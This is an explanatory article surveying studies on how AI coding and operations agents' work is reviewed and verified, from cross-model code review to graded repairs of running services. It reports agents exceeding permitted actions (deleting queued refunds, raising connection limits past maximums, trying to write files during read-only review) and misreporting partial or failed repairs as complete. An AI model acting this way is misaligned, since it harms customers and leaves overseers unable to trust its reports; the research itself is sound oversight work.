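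GPT-5.4 caught the most errors, but it also reported more faults that matched none of them. Song's main test uses a score that combines the last two columns, and on that score GPT-5.4 and a new Claude session did not differ significantly. On the ten Python modules, the new Claude session had the higher combined score (40.7% against 37.2%). GPT-5.4 caught slightly more of the errors in the code, but a larger share of Claude's findings were right. Using a different model was not enough to improve on self-review, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

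A different model can also raise false alarms of its own. Song sorted the other models' unmatched findings by keyword and attributed 187 of 1,995 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of the 187, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, possibly because its training data didn't cover it.

The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, only files into which another session had transcribed the findings. In one of the same-session runs, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded that run. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which another model had crashed, run out of time or returned unreadable output, so the figures for review by other models cover only sessions in which those models finished and returned readable output.

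The matching program was crude as well. It could give credit for a finding that named the right line but described the wrong problem. It also looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's findings, since 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews in the first run were in English.

### How much the blind spots overlap

Combining two reviews gave the clearest advantage. In the first run, the new Claude session caught 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64. They overlapped on 35, so together they caught 85, or 56.7%. Two new Claude sessions together caught 64, or 42.7%.

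GPT-5.4 may have caught the extra errors because it is a skilled reviewer rather than because it differs from Claude. On the 29 pieces with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two models missed the same errors more often than they would have if they failed independently. Of the same 150 errors, Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 150 × (94 ÷ 150) × (86 ÷ 150) ≈ 54 errors, but both missed 65. Eckhardt and Lee predicted this pattern for programmers working separately, because some errors are hard for everyone.

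Song also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked independently and at random from three wrong options, they would have matched only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so two leading models from different companies may be less diverse than they seem.

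Coding agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, all ten agents failed to complete the same 16% of the 280 chains of requests on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%. If the agents had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one chain in each group. Stronger agents completed more of the requests, but not a different set of them, so a weaker agent is unlikely to be good at the tasks a stronger one finds difficult.

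### Ten reviewers and 21,800 verdicts

Cuadron and Gupta also tested review on real mistakes made by agents. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, including its own.

They summarise each reviewer's accuracy with Youden's J:

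J = share of wrong changes rejected + share of correct changes accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer scores 1. One that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0. None of the ten reviewers scored above 0.15, and on average their verdicts were right 53% of the time. Four of them show the range:

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | J | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
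|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The likelihood ratios are calculated from the other columns and leave out the few reviews without a verdict. For a rejection, the ratio compares how often the reviewer rejects wrong changes with how often it rejects correct ones.

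The seven lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. The three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Approval from any reviewer in the table was almost no evidence that a change was correct. A rejection by a Claude model was some evidence that a change was wrong, but such rejections were rare.

These results are far worse than the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured for GPT-5 in a fresh context. Recognising which issues were difficult may have raised that score, but it doesn't help here, because every wrong change is paired with a correct change for the same request.

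Each reviewer worked in a fresh container, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes for running its tools, and could write its own tests. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer's tests ran and exercised the code. Counting only these reviews changes none of the rates by more than two percentage points.

The reviewers had no reliable source of the expected results. They did not have the hidden tests or a report from someone who had used the feature, so, much like an agent that writes its own tests, they had to decide for themselves what the request meant. Their tests failed the wrong implementation and passed its correct counterpart in only 2% to 13% of the usable pairs. In a separate exercise, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the human developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites.

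Some disagreements may be due to the specifications, which models wrote and other models checked. But every author had met the same specification in another attempt, so none of the specifications can have been impossible to follow.

### A different model can be stricter without being better

Although the reviewers did not know who had written the code, each GPT model accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong changes, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong changes. This looks like a strong argument for having a different model do the review.

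However, each GPT model also rejected only 14% to 34% of its own correct changes, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct changes. When a GPT model reviewed another model's code instead of its own, it rejected 30 to 36 percentage points more of the wrong changes and 27 to 31 points more of the correct ones, so J changed little. A likely explanation is that a model reads a specification much as it did when it wrote the code, and objects when another author has read it differently, regardless of which reading is correct.

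Claude Opus 5.5 also accepted 91% of its own wrong changes, compared with 75% of other models' wrong changes. For most of the other lenient reviewers, the difference was small or could have been due to chance.

Whether a review helps or harms can also depend on which model reviews which. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, review each other's drafts. After review, more of Codex's solutions passed, but fewer of Claude's did. Claude had written better first drafts and checked them more thoroughly, so Codex had fewer real mistakes to find. According to the study, a reviewer in this position tends to rewrite working code instead. Because the two models started from different levels, the study doesn't claim that the direction of review caused the result.

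The pilot by Xu and Chen seems to point the other way. Codex and Claude each answered ten of 20 questions about an existing program, then reviewed the other's answers. Codex raised an important point about six of Claude's answers, and Claude raised one about two of Codex's. But a single Claude session decided which findings were important, the tasks involved no edits, and the researchers did not test whether acting on the findings would have improved anything. A reviewer that finds more to criticise in an answer may still make it worse by rewriting it.

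### Giving the reviewer a test result

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) kept the reviewers the same and changed the evidence they received. The study used 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench issues, and 101 of those attempts had failed. Most failed because the patch left out a case or a check. Such omissions are hard to see because a patch shows only what the agent changed.

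In one case, the agent had to make Django reject any value other than true or false for a certain search option. It wrote a patch that checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, and added a test. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1. To someone reading the patch, the condition would look sensible and be in the right place.

Model reviewers missed many faults when they had only the patch. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted all nine incomplete patches in a preliminary set. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the faults it was looking for. Guo and colleagues then organised the reviewers' evidence into the changed code, the requirements it seemed to cover, and possible omissions that a model had suggested. Nobody had checked these omissions by running the code. With this evidence, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches in the preliminary set but also rejected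 86% of the acceptable ones.

For 122 further attempts, the researchers compared this unchecked evidence with the results of SWE-bench's official tests:

| Reviewer | Faulty patches rejected: unchecked evidence | Acceptable patches rejected: unchecked evidence | Faulty patches rejected: test results | Acceptable patches rejected: test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
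| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When given unchecked evidence, the reviewers rejected acceptable patches almost as often as faulty ones. When given test results, five of the six caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer acceptable ones. The sixth, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, also caught more faulty patches but rejected slightly more acceptable ones. Model size poorly predicted review quality.

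The right-hand columns overstate the reviewers' ability because the official test results they were given also determined which patches counted as faulty. The reviewers effectively had the answer and only needed to read it correctly. Guo and colleagues call these results an upper bound. Some models still misread the evidence. In the false rejections examined in another set, the reviewer wrote that the tests had failed while quoting a result showing that they had passed. When a test clearly passes or fails, it is safer to let the harness act on the result directly, as a Stop hook does.

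"Groundability" in the paper's title means that an independent check can settle the disputed question. A test that sets the Django option to 1 would show whether the patch was complete, but it is hard to think of that test when no official one exists.

### How much can a team automate without the official tests?

Guo and colleagues also built a review procedure that a team could actually use:

1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
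2. Reject it if a program that examines the code without running it finds an error that the patch introduced.
3. Have a model write a test for the requested behaviour, and keep the test only if it fails on the unpatched code. Then reject the patch if it fails the test and accept it if it passes.
4. Send anything still undecided to Llama 3.1 8B, which votes five times and may answer "uncertain".

The second step counts an error against a patch only if the patch caused it. Before the researchers added this condition, the step rejected two correct patches in the preliminary set for faults that were already in the code.

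The procedure decided 89% of 121 held-out cases, and a third of its decisions were wrong. It rejected 76% of the faulty patches but also 66% of the acceptable ones. The first three steps settled only 36 cases. The other 85 went to the small reviewer, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

Passing a generated test was very weak evidence that a patch was correct. Only 30% of the patches that passed were correct, about the same share as among all non-empty submissions. Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82% were wrong. Both percentages seem to come from only about 20 patches in total.

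A test that fails on the old code detects some difference the patch makes, but it can still leave out the difficult case. For the Django option, a test using the text "yes" would fail before the patch and pass after it, even though the patched code still accepted the number 1.

### Working out the problem from the patch

A reviewer who reads the complaint first may see in the patch what the complaint led them to expect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, tried to prevent this by hiding the complaint for part of the review. Their procedure, called RETRACE, runs after an agent has produced a patch:

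1. **Forward reconstruction.** The model receives the issue and the record of the agent's investigation, but not the patch. It writes down the evidence the agent found, the reasoning that connects it to the issue, and the repair that the agent intended.
2. **Backward reconstruction.** The model receives the patch and the record of the work, but without the issue or any restatement of it. It describes the problem that the patch appears to solve, including when the problem occurs and how the behaviour changes.
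3. **Comparison.** The model compares this description with the real issue and labels them the same, partly the same or different. It also lists what is missing or in conflict.
4. **Reconciliation.** The model checks the patch against the intended repair from the first step. It then decides whether to submit the patch, revise the code, reconsider the reasoning, or do both.

If the patch needs more work, the agent receives a specific plan for revising it, and the backward reconstruction starts again with the new patch. The process ends when the model approves the patch or the agent has used up its allowed revisions.

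Suppose an issue is about a search that fails on both empty and very long text, but the patch handles only empty text. A reviewer who has read the issue might assume that the patch covers both. A model given only the patch would probably describe a bug with empty text, and comparing that description with the issue would show that the patch doesn't handle long text.

Li and colleagues compared RETRACE with the agent working alone and with Self-Refine, an ordinary form of self-review in which the model checks its patch against the issue and revises it up to three times:

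| Model and harness | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with Self-Refine | Solved with RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, mini-SWE-agent | 500 | 281 | 274 | 316 |
| MiniMax M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 500 | 379 | 370 | 397 |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenHands | 120 | 45 | 64 | 68 |
| MiniMax M2.5, OpenHands | 120 | 75 | 77 | 84 |

On the full set of 500 tasks, RETRACE raised the success rate by 7.0 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 3.6 for MiniMax M2.5, while ordinary self-review slightly lowered it for both. In the OpenHands harness, however, ordinary self-review accounted for most of GPT-5 mini's gain. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

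Both reconstructions seem to contribute. On 120 tasks, GPT-5 mini solved 60 alone, 68 with only the forward or only the backward reconstruction, and 73 with the complete procedure. The cost per task was about the same as for the agent alone, because the stages reuse much of the same text and the provider charges less for text it has already processed.

The same model writes the patch and carries out every step of the review, so the review is independent only in that each step withholds some information from the model. This can reveal a patch that solves a different problem from the one reported, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes both when writing the patch and when reading it backwards. A model that didn't account for 1 being equal to `True` would probably describe the Django patch as rejecting everything except true and false, and the comparison would show no difference.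 In the payment service, the backward description would exactly match the complaint about checkout errors, and neither would mention the refunds.

### Reviewers that are ordinary programs

Ordinary programs that apply fixed rules can detect some mistakes without a model. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used these deterministic checks on agents that had to collect figures with tools and report a total. One recalculated the total from the tools' results, and another checked whether the agent had made every tool call the task required.

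Together the two checks caught 96% of the failed runs and flagged none of the 63 successful ones. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so he tested them unchanged on 120 more runs. They caught 93% of the new failures and again flagged none of the 64 successful runs. With 64 cases, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse as a judge in another part of the study. It detected 55% of failures and raised a false alarm in about 5% of healthy cases. It recognised all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted information. A rule about totals would not catch a drifting goal, so judges and checks can complement each other.

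Dubey then used the checks to trigger repairs. The harness returned a failed run to the last point where the agent was gathering facts and let it continue from there. Rerunning that part alone recovered 16% of the failures, since a new attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. Telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%. The share of successful runs rose from 52% to 73%. The repairs took about one extra model call per run and broke no successful runs.

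Giving the agent more detail did not help. When the message also included the values the check had found, which often contained the correct total, the agent recovered 36% of the failures. The difference between 36% and 45% may be chance, but the agents could evidently correct themselves without being given the answer.

Fixed rules suit these tasks unusually well because the correct total follows from information the harness already has. No such rule can establish whether a new feature does what a user meant. But many changes have some consequence that a rule can check, as in the script that compares the shop's refunds with its bank account.

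### When the review itself fails

A fault in the harness can also produce a false green. Xu and Chen found three such faults in the program they had built to run reviews. The program could count a review as complete when the reviewer had received only 1% of the text and found nothing wrong with it. It also accepted a review that the user had cancelled while the process was shutting down, and one whose process had ended with an error after producing a well-formed verdict.

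They found the third fault after they had started collecting data for a larger study. The program had not saved the exit codes, so they could not tell which reviews the fault had affected. They set aside the 25 completed observations and two unfinished ones, and started again. A team that counts "no problems found" as evidence needs a record showing that the reviewer received the whole patch and finished normally.

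The reviewer may also need protection from instructions to edit the code. When Xu and Chen explicitly asked Codex to write files during a read-only review, it tried in all five trials, but every attempt failed. For Claude's five trials, the researchers removed its writing tools altogether. The files stayed unchanged in all ten trials.

### Cost, delay and false alarms

Reviewing an answer can take longer than producing it, or only a small fraction of the time. In the pilot by Xu and Chen, Claude typically took 118 seconds to review an answer that Codex had produced in 78, while Codex took 25 seconds to review one that Claude had produced in 283. Eight of the 20 reviews found something important. That sample is too small to give a precise rate (the 95% interval is 19% to 64%), and it isn't clear how a team could have known in advance which answers to review.

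Investigating false alarms can take more work than the review itself. Suppose ten of every 100 changes are wrong, and GPT-6 Astra reviews them with the error rates that Cuadron and Gupta measured. It would reject about six of the wrong changes and 53 of the 90 correct ones, so somebody would have to investigate 59 rejections to find six mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 would reject about two of the wrong changes and seven of the correct ones, and miss the other eight mistakes.

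Rejecting correct changes does less harm than it might seem if the agent handles the rejections itself. Cuadron and Gupta told agents that some of their correct work had failed verification, and the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. When they rejected one correct change in ten, the share of chains completed fell by at most two percentage points. Rejecting half of the correct changes removed most of the benefit of an outside check. In the review experiment, GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half of the correct changes and, unlike the outside check, also missed 40% of the wrong ones.

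A true report that something is wrong helps much more. After the message "verification failed" and one chance to repair the work, the ten agents completed 59% of the chains on average, up from 51%. The message contained no diagnosis, but it was reliable because it came from the hidden tests. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. But the repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which something stopped working rose by three to nine percentage points.

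Outside an experiment, such a report usually has to come from a person. Reading every patch is slow, and experienced reviewers disagree. The maintainers recruited by METR rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had once accepted. Cuadron and Gupta cite several 2026 studies as signs that some teams are already reviewing agents' work less closely. They advise users to try the feature before giving the agent its next request and to say what went wrong, which is less work than a full code review.

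## Checking repairs to running services

Most of the experiments so far judged a patch before anyone depended on it, so the team could discard a bad one without harm. But a change to a running service takes effect immediately, and a mistake can affect customers while the agent is still checking. Restoring the old setting does not recover an order that the service lost in the meantime.

A running service can also be partly broken, so engineers track service level indicators, which measure the service customers receive. Common ones are the share of requests that get a useful answer, the time requests take (latency) and the share that fail (the error rate). For latency, engineers usually look at percentiles, because a typical value can hide a slow minority. If the median checkout takes 0.3 seconds but the 99th percentile is 20 seconds, one checkout in a hundred takes at least 20 seconds.

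A health check can pass while these indicators are very poor, because it usually tests one path through the program at one moment and adds almost no load. Even a check that followed the same path as customers' requests would often miss a partial failure. If 5% of requests fail at random, three checks in a row will all pass about 86% of the time (0.95³).

### Two gates after the agent has finished

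Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, graded agents' repairs by how the service behaved afterwards. They built 20 tasks around three applications: a workplace chat system, an online shop and a business-management program. Each task starts a fresh copy of the application, plants one or more faults and sends it steady traffic. The agent can read logs and measurements, can change only certain things, and has an hour. Grading then goes as follows:

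1. The harness stops the agent, so that it can't influence the measurements.
2. At the start of the next traffic cycle, the harness begins measuring the service under fresh traffic for three minutes. The outcome gate passes if the indicators stay within limits that the researchers took from a healthy copy before the trials.
3. For the safety gate, the harness restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the repair is still in place.
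4. The safety gate also requires that the agent changed only what the task allowed, and that protected data and safeguards are intact.
5. The repair counts only if both gates pass. Missing evidence counts as a failure.

The agent cannot see any of these checks, and no language model takes part in the grading. On every task, a scripted reference repair passed and an agent that did nothing failed.

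Suppose the shop runs refunds and other background jobs from a queue, and somebody has set the number of workers too low. Twelve jobs arrive each minute and the workers finish ten. The agent finds 600 jobs waiting and an hour's delay before a new one starts, and it deletes the whole queue.

Three minutes later only six jobs are waiting, and a new job starts within about 36 seconds. If the limit is a minute, the repair passes the outcome gate. But it fails the safety gate for three reasons, each enough on its own: the worker setting is still wrong after a restart, the 600 deleted jobs included refunds the shop owes, and the task did not allow the agent to delete anything.

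Fu and colleagues designed the safety gate to stop shortcuts like this, which also include switching off traffic and granting permissions too broadly. It is unclear how often agents try them. When four language models judged the same 2,272 records, the share they flagged as at least suspicious ranged from 15% to 68%.

### Recovery is weak evidence of a safe repair

Ten models made 3,000 attempts in total at 20 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, while the two weakest models passed about 26%. With so few tasks, the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-6 Astra had only a 41% chance of passing the same task three times in a row.

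The two gates often disagreed:

| | Safety gate passed | Safety gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gate passed | 1,139 | 990 |
| Outcome gate failed | 246 | 625 |

A team that looked only at the indicators would have approved 71% of the attempts, and nearly half of those approvals would have been wrong. The outcome gate passed 82% of the safe attempts and 61% of the unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Agents' own tests had a similar ratio in the study by Wang and colleagues, although here an independent grader, rather than the agent, took the measurements.

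In one task, the chat system's messages fail after somebody turns on a strict mode, and the fault involves both a pool of database connections and a membership rule. All 150 attempts passed the outcome gate, but 135 of them failed the safety gate.

Extra reasoning hardly helped. For the eight models with five effort settings, the average cost more than doubled from the lowest setting to the highest, while the pass rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that may be due to chance. People may do much better on such work. In DBA-Bench, a separate benchmark cited by Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

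### When is a repair finished?

In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, usually within minutes. Yet 672 of these attempts failed. (The detailed analysis counts somewhat more failures overall than the table of gate results does, so these figures are approximate.)

About half of the 672 failed only the outcome gate. In some, the agent stopped while a queue was still draining or a service was still restarting. More often, the fault had left damage, such as a backlog or duplicated records, that correcting the setting did not clear. In the online shop's only task, which involved a database setting, agents made the right change in 93% of attempts but passed only 34%.

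Nearly all the others failed the safety gate, often because the agent had spoiled its own repair. In 145 cases it moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it set the number of database connections correctly but then raised it past the permitted maximum.

Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to know when to stop. Once the right repair was in place, agents that reported completion within two minutes passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19%. Comparisons within single tasks showed the same trend. But an agent that still sees errors has good reason to keep working, so a long delay may be a result of a failing repair rather than the reason it failed. The same caution applies to the finding that agents making nine or more read-only checks after the repair passed less often (52%) than those making fewer than five (63%).

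Agents also reported many partial repairs as complete. On the tasks with several faults, 595 attempts included only part of the reference repair. In 549 of them, the agent declared the work done, and 15 of the 595 passed.

To test whether a false report could pass the grading, the researchers altered one task so that an outside program reintroduced the database fault about once a second, and no repair could last. In 17 attempts, the agent reported the fault resolved 11 times, and the outcome gate rejected all 11 reports. Each report followed a test write that had succeeded in the second before the fault returned. A single successful write was poor evidence of a repair, and a minute of repeated writes would have exposed the problem.

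An agent's check also depends on the readings its tools return. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) gave five agents out-of-date values, such as an old census figure when the task asked for the current population. On average, the agents handled these cases properly only half the time, though they nearly always coped when a tool returned an error. If a monitoring page stopped updating before a repair, an agent that reads it could wrongly conclude that the repair worked or that it failed.

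### Sixty faults in an hour

In practice, faults also arrive while the agent is still dealing with earlier ones. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) planted about 60 faults in a running application over an hour, with about six active at a time. Some were code changes that had passed the service's unit tests. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. Every two minutes, the harness started the agent with the alert history and the agent's saved notes. The harness removed each fault after four to twelve minutes.

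The researchers counted a repair if the agent acted on an affected service and the symptom then disappeared and stayed away, all before the harness removed the fault. If no symptom had appeared, they checked instead that the faulty setting or code was now correct.

The researchers compared ten methods, most of them with two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. The most successful was a script that used no language model and matched each alert to a fixed action, such as a restart.

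Most agents were acting on the right service. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, carried out 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them were on faults that it never repaired. For another agent, OpenSRE, 28 of 30 actions were on such faults. Some agents diagnosed the fault correctly but chose the wrong remedy. In one case, Claude Code needed to return a service with a bad program version to the previous one. It first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the harness rejected. It then rolled back to the previous version, but the harness removed the fault two minutes later, before the repair could take effect.

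That case also shows how much the schedule lowered the repair rate. In a successful repair of the same kind of fault, the service took about five minutes to recover after the right action. ReAct repaired half of the faults when Tian and colleagues planted only five and left them in place, 18% with ten faults, and 0.6% in the full runs. The short runs also differed in other ways, so load is only one likely reason for the difference.

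The researchers also measured whether customers were better off with an agent than without one. For each run, they counted the requests that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds, then divided by the count from a run with the same faults and no agent. The result was above 100% for seven of the 19 combinations of method and model. The worst, at 150%, was an agent that used Kimi K2.5 to make one plan every two minutes. The same agent scored 94% with GPT-5.6 Luna. These comparisons are noisy, since an agent called ORBIT scored 93% and 99% without ever changing anything.

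Agents could report whether each incident was resolved, but Tian and colleagues scored only what the system recorded, so the study doesn't show how often agents reported a failed repair as successful. The script's rule shows the risk of treating a successful action as a repair. It marked an incident resolved once its action had succeeded, although only four of its 179 actions were applied to a fault that it later repaired.

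### Undoing changes that make things worse

If agents often choose the wrong remedy, one answer is to let them try remedies and reverse the harmful ones. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built an agent system that does this for cloud services. It gives the state of the service a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Each attempted repair follows three steps:

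1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Run the planned commands, at most 20 of them.
3. Calculate the severity again. If it is no higher than before, keep the changes. Otherwise, restore the recorded state.

Severity may rise in the middle of a repair, as in these illustrations from the paper:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Keep |
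| Upgrade a program | 15, 22, 11 | Keep |
| Install a faulty version | 15, 24, 30 | Undo, back to 15 |

Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule, the severity between repairs never exceeds the severity at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. It also doesn't cover severity during a repair. In the third example, customers would experience a severity of 30 before the undo.

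The rule can only detect problems that the score includes. It would have kept the payment agent's longer timeout, because the checkout alerts would have stopped and the lost refunds raised no alert. A repair can also lower the severity while causing a new problem. If all the weights are one, clearing two minor alerts while breaking one commitment to customers lowers the severity from two to one.

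*STRATUS* saves the earlier state of each thing it changes so that it can undo the changes in reverse order. This suits Kubernetes, where engineers declare the state they want and Kubernetes brings the system into line, so restoring a setting mostly means declaring the old one again. If a command has no matching undo, *STRATUS* refuses it or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

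On two sets of simulated incidents, *STRATUS* succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. Chen and colleagues regard undoing and retrying as the key to its success on complex repairs. But the ratio compares whole systems with different tools, so it does not isolate the effect of undoing and retrying. One of the two sets, ITBench, counts a repair as successful when the alert clears, and on eight of its 18 repair problems, a loop of restarts can clear the alert without fixing anything.

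A later comparison is less flattering. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, some of whom had worked on *STRATUS*, tested it and two coding agents on 90 problems. They judged a repair by the state of the system and not by its alerts. Both *STRATUS* and Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Agent | Repaired in a quiet system | Repaired with unrelated disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| *STRATUS* | 78.5% | 61.1% |
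| Claude Code | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Clark and colleagues credit *STRATUS*'s lead in the quiet system to undoing and retrying, but the lead is only three points. *STRATUS* fell well behind when there were brief, harmless disturbances such as dropped requests. This may be because a disturbance at the wrong moment raises the severity and makes *STRATUS* undo a good repair, but these figures can't confirm it.

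Retrying lets an agent succeed without understanding the fault. In the quiet system, *STRATUS* repaired 62% of the cases it had first misdiagnosed, compared with 89% of those it had diagnosed correctly. It typically needed about twice as many attempts when the diagnosis was wrong. A recovered service is therefore weak evidence that the agent's explanation is correct, and a team may be recording a guess if it lists that explanation as the cause.

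### What an undo cannot restore

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is impossible when an application keeps its own state or interacts with the outside world. A shop, for example, can restore a setting but cannot unsend an email, and it can recover money paid to the wrong customer only by asking for it back. Engineers call this kind of offsetting action "compensation", and it can fail too.

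Restoring the agent can also cause problems. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's conversation and its working environment to an earlier point, and keeps notes on what the agent has already tried. This works only where the program can save and restore the whole environment, which it cannot do with a bank. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a restored agent may write a request slightly differently the second time, so that the server treats it as new. In a payment service, the customer would pay twice, and the paper cites a study that demonstrated such a double payment.

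Overload can also outlast the change that caused it. In one *SREGym* problem, a busy service times out each request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the shortage ends. In problems like this, correcting or undoing the faulty setting does not end the overload. The agent also has to remove the resource limit that made the service vulnerable and restart the service to clear the traffic.

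Some designs restrict what the agent may do. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for responding to cyberattacks, acts alone only on steps it classes as reversible, such as isolating an email or ending a user's session. A person must approve wiping data or destroying a credential. The classification is imperfect, since a user whose session ends may lose unsaved work. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), an agent can propose only seven kinds of action. An ordinary program checks each proposal before anything runs, and a separate agent then approves or rejects it.

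Such protections are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on bad information, and fewer could reverse effects outside the agent's own system.

### What simulated incidents leave out

In all of these trials, the researchers knew what they had broken, so they could trigger the fault again, look up the setting they had planted and list the changes a good repair might make. In a real outage nobody has that list, and a team may be able to repeat only the part of the safety gate that restarts the service.

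A short trial misses slow problems. Three minutes of traffic would not reveal a leak that takes a day to use up the machine's memory, or a fault that appears only in the monthly accounts. Testing on a fresh copy of an application also misses the forgotten weaknesses of an old one, such as a refund query that often hangs.

Agents at a real company might succeed more or less often than these rates suggest. They might have years of incident reports and an engineer to ask, and would rarely face 60 faults in an hour. But they would also meet false alarms, where the right response is to change nothing. *Incident-Arena* has no such task, and the agents that Gloaguen and colleagues studied often edited code that was already correct. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of published research, found that most evidence for checking agents' actions against a live system, and for rolling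 them back, comes from code repositories and test installations.

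## What happens when agents change real systems

Ordinary work has no hidden tests or planted faults to judge a change by, so researchers can instead search the histories of software projects for signs of later trouble, such as a bug fix or a revert (a change that undoes an earlier one). These histories cover many thousands of changes, but teams decide which jobs to give to agents, so a difference between agents' code and people's code may come from the kinds of jobs each was given.

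Incident reports are weaker evidence because each describes a single failure and usually comes from a company protecting its reputation or from anonymous employees.

### Tests that run the code and check little

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined the tests in 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in public projects to find out how many of the tests would detect a wrong result.

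Suppose a customer of the shop orders a shirt for $20 and shoes for $50, pays $5 for delivery, and returns the shirt. The shop keeps the delivery fee, so it owes her $20. Here are a weak and a strong test of the function that calculates her refund:

```
def test_refund_weak():
    amount = refund_amount(order, returned=["shirt"])
    assert amount is not None

def test_refund_strong():
    amount = refund_amount(order, returned=["shirt"])
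    assert amount == 20
```

Both tests run the same code, so a tool that measures how much code the tests run would rate them equally. But if the function returned 25, 75 or −20, the weak test would pass and the strong one would fail.

Banik and colleagues used a program to sort 86,156 sets of edits to test files by the assertions they added. It rated a set strong if it compared values or checked for a particular error, content or type. It rated a set weak if it added no assertions, or checked only that a result existed, that a condition was true, that one function had called another, or that the output matched a saved copy. By this measure, 80.2% of the sets were weak.

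That figure probably understates the quality of the tests, because an edit may add a few lines to a file that already has strong assertions. New files give a fairer picture, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

The sorting program looked only at the form of an assertion, so it would also rate `assert amount == 25` as strong, although that amount wrongly includes the delivery fee. It would seem to rate `assert is_refundable(order)` as weak, although that assertion checks everything a true-or-false function returns. The program agreed with human labels on 86.7% of a sample of 384 edits. The study did not cover tests written by people, so it can't show whether agents' tests are worse.

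Strong assertions were also more common in test edits for bug fixes (25.6%) than in those for new features (18.2%).

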